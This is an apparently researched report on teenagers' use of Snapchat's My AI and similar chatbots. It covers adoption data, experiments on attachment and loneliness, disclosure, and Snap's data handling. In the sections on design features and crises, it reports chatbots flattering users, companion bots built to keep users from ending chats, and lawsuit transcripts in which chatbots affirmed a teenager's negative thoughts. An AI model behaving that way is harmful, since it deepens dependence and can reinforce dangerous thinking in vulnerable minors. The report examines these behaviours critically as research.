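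The ICO's decision on My AI includes Snap's own figures, which don't depend on children's memories. They cover the weeks when only paying Snapchat+ subscribers had the chatbot and the month when everyone received it. Dividing teenagers' share of My AI's users by their share of the people who had access to it shows whether they were more likely than adults to use it. A ratio of 1 would mean they were equally likely.

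| Who had My AI | Share of My AI users aged 13 to 17 | Share of comparison group aged 13 to 17 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers only | 35.5% of daily users, 1 March to 18 April 2023 | 25.5% of daily Snapchat+ subscribers, March 2023 | 1.4 |
| Everyone, from 19 April 2023 | 13% of monthly users, April 2023 | 14.5% of daily Snapchat users, figure supplied in May 2024 | 0.9 |

Based on the same shares, teenage subscribers were about 1.6 times as likely as adult subscribers to use My AI on a given day: (35.5 ÷ 25.5) ÷ (64.5 ÷ 74.5). After the general release, teenagers appear to have been about 12% less likely than adults to use it.

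Taken at face value, these numbers suggest that teenagers who paid for Snapchat+ were unusually keen on the chatbot, but that adults tried it at least as readily as teenagers once it appeared in everyone's chat list. Pinning the chatbot there might well have that effect, since adults can be as curious about it as teenagers. The figures give no sign that the general release especially attracted minors.

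But the drop from 1.4 to 0.9 could come entirely from the way Snap counted. A daily count gives more weight to people who return often, while a monthly count includes each person once, however often they use the chatbot. Suppose that 13 teenagers and 87 adults use a chatbot during a 30-day month, each teenager on 15 days and each adult on five. Teenagers are 13% of the monthly users. On an average day, 6.5 teenagers and 14.5 adults use it, so teenagers are 31% of the daily users. The real April users could also have included a group of teenagers who used the chatbot much more often than adults did, and the monthly share would not show this.

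The dates also don't match, because the 14.5% comes from figures that Snap supplied a year after the April launch, and the app's audience may have changed in the meantime. Everyone had the chatbot for only 12 days of April 2023. Snap gave the ICO a figure that would allow a better comparison, the teenage share of My AI's average daily users in September 2023, but the ICO redacted it in the published decision. The ICO also redacted the user totals, so outsiders can't calculate what proportion of teenage accounts used the chatbot.

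Another weakness is that Snap's age data may be wrong, because children can give a false birth date or use a parent's account. In Ofcom's 2024 survey, parents reported that just under two in ten children aged 3 to 7 used Snapchat for messages or calls, although its minimum age is 13. Some of the users counted as adults in Snap's figures are presumably children.

Even perfect counts would not show whether default placement led young people to use the chatbot, because on 19 April the chatbot went from subscribers to the general public. Snap told the ICO that it sometimes releases features to subscribers first to see how its most engaged users receive them. Comparing those users with the general public provides only weak evidence of what would have happened if the public had received the same chatbot in a menu.

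### Other explanations for My AI's early lead

Snapchat's My AI differed from ChatGPT in several ways besides its position, such as needing no new app or account. That must have encouraged use, particularly among younger children, but a chatbot in Snapchat's settings menu would have had the same advantage. The 2023 survey therefore can't separate the effect of building a chatbot into an app from the effect of pinning it to the top of the screen.

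Price explains little of the gap with ChatGPT, because ChatGPT also had a free version. But price could explain much of My AI's growth in April 2023, when Snap made the chatbot free and showed it to all users at the same time.

Novelty probably played a part too. My AI arrived when few children had spoken to a chatbot of this kind, and trying it once took only a few seconds. AI for Education lists a 43% fall in usage over the summer of 2023 but doesn't name the tools. Children may have grown bored, or they may have had no homework to use them for.

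Snapchat's popularity with teenagers could also explain some of My AI's use. In the American survey, 55% of teenagers used Snapchat and 46% opened it every day, and girls were more likely to use it than boys (61% against 49%). A chatbot anywhere in such an app would reach many teenagers, and more girls than boys. This weakens the evidence from the British girls who used My AI but not ChatGPT. Their use shows that a popular app can introduce teenagers to a chatbot they hadn't looked for, but some of the girls might have found My AI even if it hadn't been pinned.

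The influence of friends is harder to separate from that of placement. A teenager may try My AI because a friend added it to a group chat and it answered a question there, but the friend may have noticed it only because it was at the top of the chat list. In that case, the placement led both of them to use the chatbot, although the teenager would say that a friend had recommended it.

ChatGPT's later growth is good evidence that young people will take up a chatbot without default placement. It is not pinned in a social app that teenagers already use, but it is now much more widely used than the chatbots that are. The gap between boys and girls has also closed, at least in the United States, where 59% of boys and 58% of girls used ChatGPT in late 2025. Schoolwork gave children a reason to look for it, and many could also have come across it at home, since 87% of the parents in the Australian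 survey had used an AI assistant.

Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) found that 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and 14% used Meta AI. Meta AI has about a third as many users as ChatGPT among both adults and teenagers, so these figures give little sign that its placement influences teenagers more than adults.

Placement may still have an effect. Without its positions in Meta's apps, Meta AI might have been used by 5% of American teenagers instead of 20%. Some children may also have learned what a chatbot was from My AI, then moved to ChatGPT because it was better at homework. In that case, pinning My AI would have increased overall chatbot use even as My AI's own share fell. Testing this would require following the same children over time, which these surveys don't do.

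### How to test placement directly

None of the studies above tested the effect of changing a chatbot's placement. If anyone has published such an experiment with minors, it isn't well known. Snap may have useful data from its test of a version that let My AI drop out of the inbox when unused. If Snap assigned that version at random and included teenagers, it could compare their later use of the chatbot with that of teenagers whose inboxes always showed it.

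A proper experiment would give every participant the same free chatbot and vary only its position, randomly assigning participants to have it pinned, in the ordinary chat list, or in a menu. The researchers would record who sent it a first message and who was still using it two months later. They would also need to ask about other chatbots, because a teenager who switches from My AI to ChatGPT hasn't reduced their chatbot use.

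Such an experiment needn't be large. Suppose that 9% of teenagers with a pinned chatbot use it every week, compared with 6% of those who have it in a menu. About 1,200 teenagers in each group would be enough by the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Teenagers in the menu group might still encounter the chatbot in group chats with friends. Researchers could deal with this by assigning whole schools or circles of friends to one version, but they would then need more participants.

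Unpinning My AI raises fewer ethical objections than pinning it, because the teenagers already have the chatbot. It also isolates the effect of placement, provided that they can still find the bot by searching. Snap would have to make the change itself, either at random or for everyone below a certain age, because teenagers who choose to unpin My AI probably disliked it already and can't be fairly compared with those who don't. If the age limit were 18, researchers could compare users just under 18 with those just over it, who should be alike in most other respects. False birth dates would make the result less accurate.

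When a company won't run an experiment, a staggered launch is a second-best test. Researchers measure the change in chatbot use in a group that has just received the chatbot, then subtract the change over the same period in a group whose access stayed the same. If weekly use of any chatbot rose from 10% to 25% in the first group and from 12% to 18% in the second, the estimated effect would be 15 minus 6, or 9 percentage points. This works only if chatbot use would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the launch. Snapchat+ subscribers are therefore a poor comparison group, since they were keener to begin with and My AI was still new to them. A launch that reached similar towns or randomly chosen accounts a few weeks apart would allow a much better comparison.

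Differences between countries could serve the same purpose. Meta's assistant reached European WhatsApp users in 2025, after many Americans had already seen it in Meta's apps. Surveys of teenagers in both places, before and after that launch, might have shown whether chatbot use rose faster in Europe than in the US. But ChatGPT was growing at the same time, and schools in different countries were changing their rules on AI, so a modest effect would be hard to detect. A launch like this also changes availability and placement together, so it can only show what happens when teenagers receive a prominent chatbot they didn't have before. A regulator deciding whether to ban only the pin would need evidence from a country where the chatbot remained available but was no longer pinned.

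## How do young people become attached to chatbots, and what does that do to them?

Teenagers may start using a chatbot because an app displays it prominently, but any attachment develops through the conversations that follow. They can also become attached to a chatbot they seek out themselves, such as ChatGPT, and not only to one pinned above their list of friends. Social scientists described bonds of this kind decades before software could hold a conversation.

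### From television hosts to chatbots that reply

Donald Horton and Richard Wohl, two American social scientists, introduced the idea of a parasocial bond in a 1956 account of radio and television. Viewers felt a friendship with a host they had never met, who looked into the camera, talked as if to one person at home and came back at the same hour every week. Later research found that lonelier people rely more on such bonds, perhaps to make up for missing company, according to *Loneliness to consumption intention*, a study of companion apps.

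Unlike a television host, a chatbot replies to the user. In *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025) compared conversations with chatbots to what psychologists know about close relationships and found some similarities. The user and the chatbot can influence each other, they can talk often and about many subjects, and the user can find the replies supportive.

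The bond is still one-sided, because the chatbot gives up no time to listen and will never need a favour in return. "Parasocial" is therefore still a fair word for it, though the effects may not be as mild as those of being a fan. The company that runs the chatbot can also change its personality or withdraw it overnight, and users have reported distress after outages and updates.

### Which design features invite attachment

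Most of the features that critics worry about encourage anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in a machine. In their review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) report that people who see a chatbot as more human and more empathetic consistently show stronger attachment to it. My AI has a name and an avatar, which presumably make it seem more human, but the studies discussed here did not test these separately from other features.

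A chatbot's memory of earlier chats hardly affected people's attachment to it over four weeks in the largest experiment on the subject. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) randomly gave some participants a chatbot with this memory, and people easily noticed the difference. One reason for the small effect may be that a warm chatbot felt personal even when it remembered nothing. Memory could matter more over months or years, and it comes up repeatedly in the posts analysed for *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about teenagers who rely too much on companion bots.

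Constant availability works differently, because the chatbot appeals partly by not being human. *What Parents Can See* (2026) cites research in which 16 to 21-year-olds valued a mental health chatbot for being anonymous, always available and non-judgemental. In another study it cites, teenagers expected such software to listen well because it had no emotions, and to keep secrets because it was outside their social world. A teenager can therefore know that My AI is a machine and prefer it for that reason.

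Chatbots also tend to agree with people. Developers train them partly on human ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right, so they rate flattering answers highly. Nagata and colleagues cite experiments in which a single conversation with a flattering chatbot left people surer of themselves and less willing to accept blame in a conflict. That could make it harder for a 14-year-old to apologise after falling out with a friend.

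The evidence on unprompted messages from chatbots is indirect. In *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a meta-analysis of studies with adolescents and young adults, health chatbots that sent reminders changed behaviour more than those that didn't. Reminders could presumably also bring people back to a companion bot, but with less benefit to their health.

Some companion bots also make it hard to end a chat. Stanford researcher Dora Zhao, interviewed for Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, says companies design them to promote engagement. It may be easy to keep users talking as they try to leave. When Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to their chatbot, 44% did so after a month of daily use. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who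 had talked to it only once.

### A chatbot among friends

A chatbot's place in the friends list is itself a cue to treat it like a friend, whatever it writes. *Teens, Tech, and Talk* (Vanhoffelen, Vandenbosch and Schreurs, 2025) points out that people use Snapchat mainly to talk to those they are close to, and that these exchanges mostly leave them in a better mood. A teenager who opens the app wanting to confide in a friend may also be inclined to confide in the chatbot and to write to it informally.

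This is plausible, but none of the experiments described here tested it. They varied how a chatbot wrote or what people discussed with it, but not whether it appeared beside the user's friends. Vanhoffelen and colleagues mention My AI's position among close contacts only as a reason their results may not apply to other chatbots. An experiment could test this by randomly varying a chatbot's position and asking participants how close they felt to the chatbot. Until someone runs one, the low personal use of My AI in the Australian survey is a reason not to assume the effect is large.

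### What happens when a chatbot writes like a friend

The best experiment on minors, *I am here for you* (2025), concerns a chatbot's writing style. Kim, Xie and Yang recruited 284 American children aged 11 to 15, each with a parent. Every child read two short conversations, in random order, in which a student complains to a chatbot that classmates ignored their ideas for a group project. In the friend-like version, the chatbot writes that it cares, is proud of the student and will always be there to listen. In the mechanical version, it is still kind, but it mentions that AI has no feelings and refers to what "many students" experience.

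The children rated both chatbots from 1 to 5.

| Average rating | Friend-like | Mechanical | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 | Yes |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 | Yes |
| Likeable | 4.39 | 3.78 | Yes |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 | Yes |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 | No |

Style had by far its clearest effect on emotional closeness, where it explained about 25% of the variation left after other factors, compared with 4% or less for the other ratings. Kim and colleagues conclude that the children found both styles similarly helpful, but this is less certain because the gap in helpfulness (0.41) was larger than the gap in trust (0.31), which was statistically significant. If designers made chatbots more mechanical, some children might find them less useful.

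Of the children who expressed a view, 67% preferred the friend-like chatbot, 14% preferred the mechanical one, and the rest liked both equally. Parents were warier, but 53% still preferred the friend-like style for their own child, while 29% preferred the mechanical one.

The children who preferred the friend-like chatbot also scored 5.3 points lower on family relationships and 6.4 points higher on anxiety than those who chose the mechanical one. These are medium-sized differences, as the standard deviation in the general population is 10 on both scales. They suggest that a warm style appeals most to children with the greatest need for company, who may also have the most to lose if the chatbot replaces people.

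But the children only read the conversations, and rating a stranger's chat as "emotionally close" is very different from becoming attached to a chatbot. The student's lines also differed slightly between the versions, with the student thanking the chatbot in the friend-like one. The families were unusually familiar with AI, since 58% of the children had already used a companion app.

Kirk and colleagues tested how talking to such a chatbot for weeks affects people, although their participants were all adults. The researchers, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, altered the internal workings of an open model to make five versions, from cold and formal to intensely warm. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

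The warm versions produced more attachment than the cold ones. On scales from 0 to 100, participants felt 10 points better understood, were 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and became 6 points more eager to seek AI companionship in future. But the pleasure wore off. People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session and only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" becoming separate from "liking", a pattern familiar from research on addiction.

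About 23% of all participants came to want their chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, an estimated one more person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, the figure was one in 11. The measure of wanting was how sad people felt when a chat ended, so this isn't addiction in any clinical sense. Much of the increase also came in the last week, when participants knew they were about to lose access.

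Attachment was highest with the moderately warm version of the chatbot and lower with the gushing one. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, they found that newer models were warmer, and that the typical 2025 model was a little over halfway to the level at which attachment peaked. Ordinary assistants have become warmer too, whether or not their makers market them as companions.

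Even so, after four weeks the difference in emotional health between the warm and cold chatbot groups was zero, with a margin of error of only 0.05 standard deviations either way. This is good evidence that warmth neither helped nor harmed the average adult over that period, but it doesn't show how either group would have fared without a chatbot.

How much of this applies to teenagers is a matter of judgement. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), a research synthesis, warns that findings from adults do not automatically apply to teenagers, though it considers teenagers likely to be more sensitive to human-like systems. The effect on attachment probably does apply, since Kim and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in children who had only read a conversation. It is less safe to assume that the finding of no harm applies. A 13-year-old is still learning how to make friends,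 which most adults already know how to do, and four weeks would be too short to show whether a chatbot had interfered with that learning.

### Do chatbots make people lonelier, or do lonely people use chatbots?

Surveys regularly find that people who confide in chatbots are lonelier than people who don't. Vanhoffelen and colleagues cite a study of Danish high-school students in which those who turned to chatbots such as My AI for social support were lonelier than non-users and felt less supported by other people. Chatbots may make teenagers lonelier, but the same result would appear if they had no effect and lonely teenagers were more likely to turn to them.

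Teenagers who use chatbots for company can be lonelier than those who don't, even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and that half of the lonely ones use a chatbot for company, compared with 10% of the others. Then 100 of the 180 users are lonely (56%), compared with 100 of the 820 non-users (12%), which makes users more than four times as likely to be lonely.

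Randomised trials avoid this problem, and so far they have found little effect. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to text or voice and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The participants sent more than 300,000 messages over four weeks. None of the assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, dependence or problematic use.

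The trial's most relevant finding for the debate about heavy use is that participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. But the researchers hadn't assigned anyone to heavy use, so this finding is no better than survey evidence. Someone having a lonely month may talk to the chatbot more. That caution applies at any age. The trial found no effect from voice or topic, but this result is weaker evidence about teenagers. Since everyone in the trial had a chatbot, it also can't be used to determine whether having one is better than having none.

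A smaller trial did include a group without a chatbot. Researchers asked 183 people to either chat with a companion bot or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day over 21 days, and found no significant difference between the groups in loneliness, social health or relationships (*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, 2025). *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. A trial this size could easily have missed a small effect, but a large one over three weeks looks unlikely.

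Studies that follow people for longer can at least show which came first. Nagata and colleagues report that in the most relevant one, anxiety and depression among Chinese adolescents predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health afterwards. Using AI to escape their problems and find company linked the teenagers' anxiety and depression to their later dependence. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports that, among more than 2,000 adults followed for a year in four Western countries, those who felt less connected to others went on to use chatbots more for company. Chatbot use also predicted more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader and more stable scale of social connection.

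The clearest evidence of displaced friendships comes from users of Character.AI. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 of them and reached 439 again about a year later. Those who were more involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person (a standardised effect of 0.14 to 0.17), and those who spent less time with people had lower wellbeing. The combined effect is tiny, as a person one standard deviation above average in chatbot use would be about 0.02 standard deviations lower in wellbeing by this route.

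Zhang and colleagues measured chatbot use and time with people in the same follow-up survey, so spending less time with people could have led to more chatbot use, rather than the reverse. For example, a user whose friends had moved away might fill the evenings with Character.AI. More than 60% of the original participants had dropped out, and the results aren't specific to teenagers.

HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* describes a Finnish study with a similar difficulty. The researchers compared Reddit posts by users of Replika, a companion app, with those of similar people, matched on their past posts. Over time the Replika users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Matching removes some of the differences between the groups, but it can't account for a bereavement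 or break-up that someone hadn't posted about. In interviews, users often said they had turned to a companion at such times.

There is better evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use than that chatbot use leads to loneliness, particularly for adolescents, though both could be true. A teenager who starts talking to a bot because of trouble at school may later find it easier than repairing a friendship, and small effects of that sort could build up over years that no study has yet covered. The discussions in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* include accounts of emotional support turning into dependence and of chatbots replacing other people. These accounts show that this happens to some teenagers but not how often, because people who are content with their chatbot have little reason to post about relying on it too much.

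### Evidence that chatbots help

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from chatbots designed for health. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found small to moderate reductions in depression, anxiety and stress among young people who used them. Many of these chatbots follow a therapeutic plan, and the effects were largest in people who already had symptoms. The results show that a chatbot can help a distressed teenager, but they are weaker evidence about My AI or Meta AI, which are general assistants in messaging apps and have no such plan.

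Ordinary chatbots seem to offer comfort in the moment. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people felt slightly better after talking to a warm chatbot than to a cold one, by 2.5 points out of 100, though the benefit shrank over the month. Even short-lived relief could matter a great deal to someone with no one else to talk to. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* suggests that companion bots may serve as a lifeline for students in acute distress and argues for studying this carefully instead of dismissing it. A population-wide average could easily hide such an effect.

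A chatbot can also both help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times and found that those who felt more supported by chatbots were a little less lonely at the next survey. A student one standard deviation higher in perceived support would score about 0.9 points lower on an eight-question loneliness scale. But the same students also became more anxious about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. A shy student might get comfort from a chatbot but lose some practice at talking to classmates.

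The balance of benefit and harm matters most for isolated teenagers, and the evidence on them is poor. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence* found that adolescents who had suffered emotional abuse were more dependent on AI. Because this was a single survey, it can't show whether the chatbot was making things worse or was the only patient listener they had.

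### Crises and the lawsuits over minors' deaths

Average effects are a poor guide to rare emergencies. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* cites tests in which researchers sent chatbots messages like those a teenager might write in a health crisis. The safeguards worked inconsistently, and companion products raised particular concern. A chatbot that agrees too readily may reinforce dangerous thinking in someone who confides in it.

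Several families have sued chatbot companies after a child's suicide. The best-known cases are a 2024 suit against Character.AI over the death of a 14-year-old in Florida and a 2025 suit against OpenAI over the death of a 16-year-old in California. The parents allege that the companies put engagement ahead of safety, built products that fostered emotional dependence, and failed to respond properly when the boys wrote about suicide. Kim and colleagues note that in the published transcripts from such cases, the chatbots use intimate and highly affirming language and sometimes agree with the young person's negative thoughts.

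The transcripts are good evidence of how the chatbots responded, and those responses alone may justify changing the chatbots. They are much weaker evidence of what caused a death, because they can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that there is no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem, but notes that vulnerable people may both use them more and be more easily harmed. Both suits involve chatbots that users have to seek out, so the cases are a poor guide to the risks of default placement.

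### Light users who met a chatbot through placement

Most research on attachment covers people who sought out a companion chatbot or agreed to talk to a chatbot every day. The main exception is Vanhoffelen and colleagues' survey of 303 pupils at five Flemish secondary schools in August and September 2023, a few months after Snap gave all Snapchat users My AI. About 70% of the pupils had messaged it at least once. These users rated how often they felt various emotions after a chat, from 1 (never) to 5 (very often). The average was 2.04 for positive emotions such as enthusiasm and 1.58 for negative ones such as distress.

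The typical pupil who met a chatbot through Snapchat seems to have felt very little about it. Younger pupils were more likely to have tried My AI and enjoyed it somewhat more, which fits the concern that younger children see chatbots as more human. The survey didn't measure attachment, and a few pupils could have been very fond of the bot despite the low average. The survey also predates several years of improvement in the underlying models.

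Interviews with 17 British children for Ofcom's *Children's Media Lives* also suggest casual use. One 13-year-old had asked ChatGPT for help with either asking someone out or breaking up with them (she couldn't remember which), and thought AI would be bad at such advice because it has no empathy. A 15-year-old asked My AI personal questions. Neither described the chatbot as a friend, but both used it for matters they might once have discussed with a friend.

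Kirk and colleagues also studied a separate group of 1,506 adults who talked to a chatbot only once. A month later, those who had talked to a warm version were not measurably keener on AI companionship than those who had talked to a cold one. Much the same probably applies to a teenager who tries a pinned chatbot out of curiosity and then ignores it.

The adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday hadn't gone looking for a companion either, since the researchers had assigned them the chatbot. People can evidently become attached to a chatbot without seeking attachment, provided they keep using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly notes that people sometimes form relationships by accident with assistants they use for work. Among Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI users, those who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship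 a year later, even after accounting for how much they already used them that way.

So when a chatbot is placed in an app by default, the number of teenagers who try it matters less than the number who go on to use it often. Pinning the chatbot could encourage frequent use by constantly reminding them of it. Nobody has published a study that follows such teenagers from their first message. Snap could check in its own records how many of the minors who tried My AI in April 2023 were still writing to it every day a year later.

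## What do young people tell chatbots, and where does the information go?

Even someone who rarely uses a chatbot may reveal something private in the first message, for example by asking about panic attacks. Researchers were studying why people confide in software before messaging apps had chatbots, and their results only partly support the common claim that people will tell a machine anything.

### Why people confide in a machine, or don't

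Some young people confide in chatbots because they don't want to be a burden. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, a study of adolescents' views on self-harm and technology, one participant explained that "you can rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying". Another found it easier to open up to a bot because it isn't human. That participant missed the emotional connection but still found AI more personable than 988, the American crisis line.

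People also tend to assume that a machine handles information more securely than a person does. *Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) cites research in which this assumption, called the "machine heuristic", made people more likely to disclose to a chatbot than to a human. For a teenager, the assumption is only partly right, because My AI won't repeat a secret at school but does keep a transcript, which a friend usually doesn't.

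Reciprocity is a third reason, since people tend to answer a personal remark with one of their own. The same work cites a study in which people told a mental health chatbot more when it also "revealed" things about itself, and others in which small talk had a similar effect. A warm manner doesn't always lead people to share more, though. In one experiment, job applicants were more willing to confide in a serious, assertive chatbot than in a cheerful one.

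How much young people disclose also depends on opportunity. *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self-Disclosure Across Different Confidants* found that adolescents open up when other people start the conversation, ask questions or simply spend time with them, which may explain why they confide mostly in caregivers and peers. A chatbot at the top of a chat list offers an opportunity to talk at any hour. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) warns that follow-up prompts such as "tell me more" keep a conversation going but may also draw out details a child would not otherwise have shared.

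Other experiments suggest the opposite. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which people revealed more to a chatbot when researchers led them to believe it was a person. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* followed an earlier study by the same researchers, in which people shared more with a human than with a humanoid robot. In health care, according to *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, distrust of algorithms may outweigh the relief of not being judged.

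Whether people would rather confide in a chatbot or a person may depend on the subject. Someone who is ashamed of a problem may gain most from a listener that can't think less of them, while someone with ordinary news may prefer to tell a person who cares about it. If so, teenagers will tell chatbots a disproportionate share of what they find hardest to say. None of these experiments tested this directly, and most studied adults.

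The few results on children are mixed as well. *Measuring Mental Wellbeing of Children via Human-Robot Interaction* cites an experiment in which preschool children were more willing to share a secret with a humanoid robot than with a human interviewer. But most of the children in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings* (2023), a study of smart speakers in the home, said they told the device no secrets. Those aged 8 and 9 were more likely to do so than older children. One child feared that a secret told to one Alexa would travel through Amazon's network and come out of somebody else's. Alexa doesn't work that way, but the child understood that the speaker is connected to a company, which the machine heuristic leaves out.

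### What minors reveal, and how often

Children have told chatbots about secrets, family conflicts and suicidal thoughts, according to *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review. Ten of the studies it covers describe children using a chatbot as a safe place to test social and emotional limits. These findings don't establish how common such conversations are.

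The best figure on frequency concerns mental health. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a nationally representative American survey, found that 19.2% of adolescents and young adults had asked a chatbot for mental health advice by 2025. A similar survey a year earlier, with slightly different wording, found 13.1%. About the same share as in the 2025 survey (19.8%) receive counselling from a professional, although asking ChatGPT one question is hardly equivalent to a course of counselling.

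Of the roughly 8 million young people this represents, about 5 million, or about 12% of the whole age group, had told nobody that they used a chatbot in this way. They may still have told somebody about the problem. Young people who had recently spoken to a doctor about their mental health were more likely to have asked a chatbot as well.

There are few figures on how often minors give chatbots their name, school or address. Surveys such as the Australian one tend to cover what children use chatbots for, not which details they type in. The people surveyed for *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a project on sexual health chatbots, were more comfortable giving a chatbot sensitive health information than details that identified them. Withholding identifying details gives teenagers little protection inside Snapchat or Instagram, because they are already logged in to an account in their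 own name or one their friends would recognise.

### Do confiding and attachment feed each other?

Telling each other things is a large part of how people grow closer. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* summarises social penetration theory, which describes how people move from sharing trivial facts to sharing fears and painful feelings as their relationship develops. A similar loop with a chatbot would begin when a teenager confides something and receives a comforting reply. The teenager would then feel closer to the chatbot and confide something more serious next time.

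Kirk and colleagues come closest to measuring this loop. In a four-week trial, they asked British adults how comfortable they were sharing personal information with their chatbot. In the first week, those who talked about emotional topics scored 4 points higher out of 100 than those who talked about politics. In the fourth week, they scored 9 points higher. The widening gap fits the loop, but it could also have appeared because people grew less willing to be personal with a chatbot that only discussed politics. The question also measured comfort rather than what participants typed.

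The same trial suggests that making chatbots colder wouldn't do much to stop people confiding in them. Average comfort with sharing was 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, and a warm style raised it by only 2.5 points. Scores on the other measures of attachment were much lower, ranging from 42 to 50.

Smaller studies support different parts of the loop. *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots* describes an experiment in which people talked to a social robot ten times over five weeks. Over time, they told it more and found its answers more comforting. *Replika in the Metaverse* cites interviews with 18 Replika users, who described relationships that started out superficial and deepened as trust and disclosure grew. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of AI companions, participants expressed dependence after describing their problems and receiving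 support. A bad reply could hurt more by then. One user who had just told the chatbot about a wife's affair was upset when it asked for the user's name.

A chatbot's own "disclosures" seem to play a part in how close people feel to it. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* found that people felt closer to a conversation partner whose replies contained more self-disclosure (a correlation of 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the differences in closeness), and that AI replies contained more of it than human ones. The AI's advantage over human partners depended on participants thinking it was human, so the effect may be weaker in an app that labels its chatbot clearly. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites another study in which even deep, reciprocal disclosure by a chatbot created no intimacy.

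*Artificial Intelligence Connectedness* proposes that teenagers who feel more connected to AI will disclose more to it, even if they use it no more often than others. The paper lists this among predictions that have not yet been tested.

### One message through My AI

Suppose a 15-year-old in Leeds who has let Snapchat use her location asks My AI which cream will clear up her skin. The ICO's decision describes how Snap would have handled that message as of 22 November 2023, the date of the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) that the regulator accepted. A DPIA is the written risk assessment that the law requires before high-risk uses of personal data.

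1. Snap combined the message with her recent messages to My AI (the ICO redacted the number), the bot's stored "Memories" of her, any personality she had given it, and her city or region. It added an age band, based on the lower of the age she had declared and the age Snap had inferred, and its own instructions for how the bot should behave.
2. Snap sent all this to OpenAI, whose model wrote a reply.
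3. Snap compared the reply with a list of terms and replaced it with an error message if it found a match. Queries on certain sensitive subjects brought up vetted information and self-help resources.
4. Snap's own software checked the query for commercial intent, which a question about skin cream would probably have shown. In that case Snap sent Microsoft the query, OpenAI's reply, the age band, an identifier for the user and technical details such as her IP address. Microsoft then supplied an advertisement, which Snap placed in the reply.
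5. Snap kept the conversation until she deleted it or for the lifetime of her account. It kept the metadata, such as the time of the message, for 180 days or until she deleted the account.

The advertisement in the fourth step was contextual, meaning that Microsoft chose it to fit the conversation. Microsoft's contract with Snap barred it from using the identifier to build a profile of her or to target her with later advertisements. Snap was less restricted and extracted keywords from queries to help it serve advertisements both in My AI and elsewhere in Snapchat, so a question about skin cream could have affected what she saw outside the chatbot.

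Few Snap employees could read her messages. Snap told the ICO that administrators approved each request for access, granted it for a short time and logged it. Snap also said it kept "certain sensitive topics" out of long-term storage. The published decision doesn't list these topics, so it is unclear whether they included acne or self-harm.

### What Snap has changed since

Snap's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force since 21 September, lists precise location among the inputs that Snap may collect through its AI features. In 2023, Snap told the ICO that My AI used only the user's city or region. The new wording covers all of Snap's AI features together, so it leaves open whether My AI now receives a teenager's exact location.

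Snap now openly says it uses chats for personalisation. In its example, a user talks to My AI about an espresso machine and then sees coffee shops highlighted on the app's map. Snap also uses chats to improve My AI's responses. It says it "may" limit how it collects, uses and stores some information about users under 18, but its policy doesn't specify which information or how. The policy also gives no retention period for My AI, though SOMI's account from October 2026 matches the 2023 description.

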